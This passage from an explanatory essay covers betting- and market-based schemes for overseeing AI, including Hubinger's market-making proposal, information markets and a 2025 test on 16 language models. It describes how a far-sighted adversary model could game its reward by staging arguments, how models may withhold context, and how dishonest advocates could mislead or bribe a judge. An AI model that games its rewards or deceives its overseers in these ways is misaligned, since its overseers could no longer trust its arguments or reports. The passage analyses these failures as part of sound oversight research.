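Judy judges each claim by what she would have taken it to mean at the start, so Bob can't call an algorithm "efficient" and later explain that he meant a technical sense Judy didn't know. Dishonest debaters used this kind of ambiguity in the OpenAI physics debates.

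Christiano suggests that when people bet on N similar claims, nobody should stake more than 1/√N of the total pool of attention points on any one of them. The typical swing from N even bets is √N times the stake, so larger stakes could bankrupt an honest advocate by chance. With a pool of 600 minutes and 100 claims, the limit is 60 minutes per claim. The bets then cover up to 6,000 minutes of study, ten times what Judy has. If each claim rests on smaller claims with bets of their own, the saving in study time can grow exponentially.

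Obfuscated arguments are a problem here too, because an advocate who can't find the faulty step doesn't know which bet to take.

### A trial with a human judge

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a small trial of a related idea. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution. Forecasters predicted what she would conclude about each after roughly 45 minutes of research, and their pay depended on their accuracy. She then researched eight of the claims, chosen at random. The forecasters didn't know in advance which eight these would be, so they had a reason to work on all ten.

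The average forecast of 19 people from forecasting and effective altruism circles scored about as well as giving a 70 per cent chance to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own estimates after three minutes' thought and forecasts by online crowd workers both scored about as badly as giving a 5 per cent chance to something that then happens. Predicting a considered verdict is therefore possible, at least for people who know something about the judge.

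A forecast from the 19 forecasters cost about 20 per cent more than asking Van Nostrand directly. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question, so a smaller group might have done almost as well for much less. Nobody in the trial was trying to mislead her, so it tested the forecasting but not the protection against dishonest advocates.

### AI safety via market making

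Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) gives the forecasting to an AI model, M, and trains a second model, Adv (for "adversary"), to upset its forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, training works like this:

1. M predicts how likely the judge will finally think a "yes" is.
2. Adv writes the text that it expects to change M's prediction most.
3. M reads the text and predicts again. These two steps repeat until M's predictions stop changing.
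4. The judge reads everything Adv wrote and gives a final probability.
5. M's reward depends on how close its predictions were to that probability, and Adv's on how far each text moved M.

Afterwards, the developers discard Adv and put their questions to M.

Suppose M initially predicts a 30 per cent chance that the supplier in the contract example can raise the price. Adv quotes the annex, M moves to 90 per cent, and Adv earns 60 points. After many contracts, M learns to predict 90 per cent from the start. Quoting clause 3 now earns Adv nothing, because M's prediction already assumes that the judge will also see the annex. Hubinger compares M's stable prediction to a market price that already reflects every argument a trader could use to move it.

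Adv must care only about its next text. If it planned ahead, it might quote clause 3 first, taking M from 30 to 10 per cent, and only then reveal the annex. It would earn 20 points and then 80, instead of the 60 it would get for revealing the annex straight away. Hubinger thinks this short-sightedness is easier to verify than the kind other proposals need, because an overseer only has to check that a model does no multi-step planning, rather than work out how far ahead it plans.

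In debate, a short transcript can settle a question whose full argument is exponentially longer. One commenter thought this approach lacked that advantage, because M predicts only what the judge would think after reading Adv's texts. Hubinger answered that Adv could cite M's own predictions on smaller questions. But the judge would then have to trust predictions they can't check, and two false predictions could support each other. For example, M's answer that 8 − 5 = 2 might rest on its answer that 2 + 5 = 8, which might rest on the first.

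The commenter also doubted that training would converge. If M always gave the final answer immediately, Adv would get no reward, so it might do better by choosing its arguments at random so that M couldn't predict them. Hubinger replied that a properly short-sighted Adv wouldn't take into account how its behaviour affects M's training.

### Paying for information at the end

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making to decisions of any kind. It starts with an example of why immediate rewards discourage honesty. An evaluator thinks an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening. A model knows a striking claim that would raise this estimate to 40 per cent, and some further context that would then lower it to 20.

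The evaluator values information by how much it improves the logarithmic score of their forecast. Judged immediately, the claim alone seems to be worth 0.31 points and the claim with its context 0.04, so the model withholds the context. Suppose instead that the evaluator waits until other copies of the model have had a chance to add information, then calculates all the rewards using the final forecast of 20 per cent. A second copy supplies the context and earns 0.09. The first copy gets −0.05 because the claim alone made the forecast worse. It would have earned 0.04 if it had included the context.

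This depends on the penalty for making corrections being small enough. In another of their examples, a true claim would improve a decision by 1 point. A misleading reply that carries little penalty seems to refute the claim, and answering that reply carries a penalty of 100 points. Because this penalty outweighs the gain, the model never makes the claim, even though a judge who heard everything would accept it.

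### The 2025 test with language models

Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a toy version of Hubinger's proposal without the training steps. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version on 16 language models, also without training. Each model played both parts. The market maker gave an answer, its reasoning and a probability, and the trader wrote one sentence meant to move that probability as far as possible. The market maker then judged again after seeing all the trader's arguments so far. This repeated until the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another, or the market maker had made ten judgements.

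The researchers compared the accuracy of the last judgement with that of the first. The next table shows the average change for each model family, in percentage points.

| Questions | GPT (5 models) | Qwen (7 models) | Llama (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas (Scruples) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| General knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
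| Basic moral judgements (ETHICS) | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Justice (ETHICS) | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. The largest gain was 20 points, for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on the justice questions. OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each became less accurate on four of the five sets.

The market may have contributed little to these gains. The market maker got up to ten attempts at each question, and the experiment had no condition in which it reconsidered its answer without a trader. The stopping rule was also loose, since it counted predictions of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 as stable even though 0.4 means "no" and 0.6 means "yes".

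More importantly, no judge reached a conclusion after full study. The market maker reported its own opinion, whereas Hubinger's M would predict a separate judge's final belief. The prompt also told the trader not to make up information. Gho and colleagues say they did not explore how the method copes with deceptive traders, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

### Lies that survive study

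Betting removes the reward for an argument that convinces only a judge who hasn't studied it fully. In the simple model of an optimiser and a judge, it replaces the score on first reading with the score after full study. The true answer's margin can still be negative, as in the example of Bob's forged amendment, and a perfect optimiser would look for other such cases. Hubinger accepts that the judge may be more convinced by false arguments than by true ones even after seeing every counterargument. He hopes that letting Adv question earlier copies of itself will expose most lies.

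The study also gives the advocates another chance to persuade Judy. When a dispute is drawn for study, winning leaves an advocate $2,000 better off than losing. Raising his chance of winning from 5 to 50 per cent would therefore be worth $900 to Bob, whether he did it with evidence, flattery or a bribe. Because the stakes are scaled up in the disputes Judy studies, this temptation is a hundred times greater than it would otherwise be. She could refuse to speak to the advocates once she has drawn a dispute, but she may need their help to understand the question.

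Forecasts can also influence the verdict they are supposed to predict. Van Nostrand read the forecasters' sources before reaching her conclusions, but the organisers had removed the forecasters' opinions and probabilities. She saw the full forecasts only afterwards, and changed none of her verdicts. Hubinger's M likewise has to predict as if its prediction had no effect on the judge, or it could make a prediction come true by outputting it.

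The problem is worse when the bettors supply all the evidence. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market that closes after collecting a set number of pieces of evidence, then picks an answer at random, favouring those with more support. Bettors then have one belief about the question and another about how the market will resolve, and they can change how it resolves by withholding evidence. With ten pieces of evidence, one piece changes an answer's share of support by 10 percentage points, but with 1,000 the change is only 0.1. Collecting more evidence therefore leaves each bettor with less to gain from withholding any, though a large group acting together could still change the result.

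### Disputes that never end

Some questions have no final verdict to bet on. One commenter on Hubinger's post imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about it ever since. If training stops after a fixed number of rounds, M learns to predict what the judge thinks at that point, which may depend mostly on the judge's background and temperament.

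Judy could cancel the bets whenever she fails to reach a conclusion, but that would help dishonest advocates. Bob expects to lose $9 on the contract if Judy understands it. If he can confuse her until she gives up, perhaps with a long argument whose flaw nobody can find, he loses nothing.

Hossain and colleagues describe an earlier market, by Srinivasan and others, that needs no verdict. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, and it pays earlier forecasters according to how well they predicted the final forecast. Honest forecasting is an equilibrium, so nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. But someone who expects the last forecaster to make a common mistake earns more by making it too.
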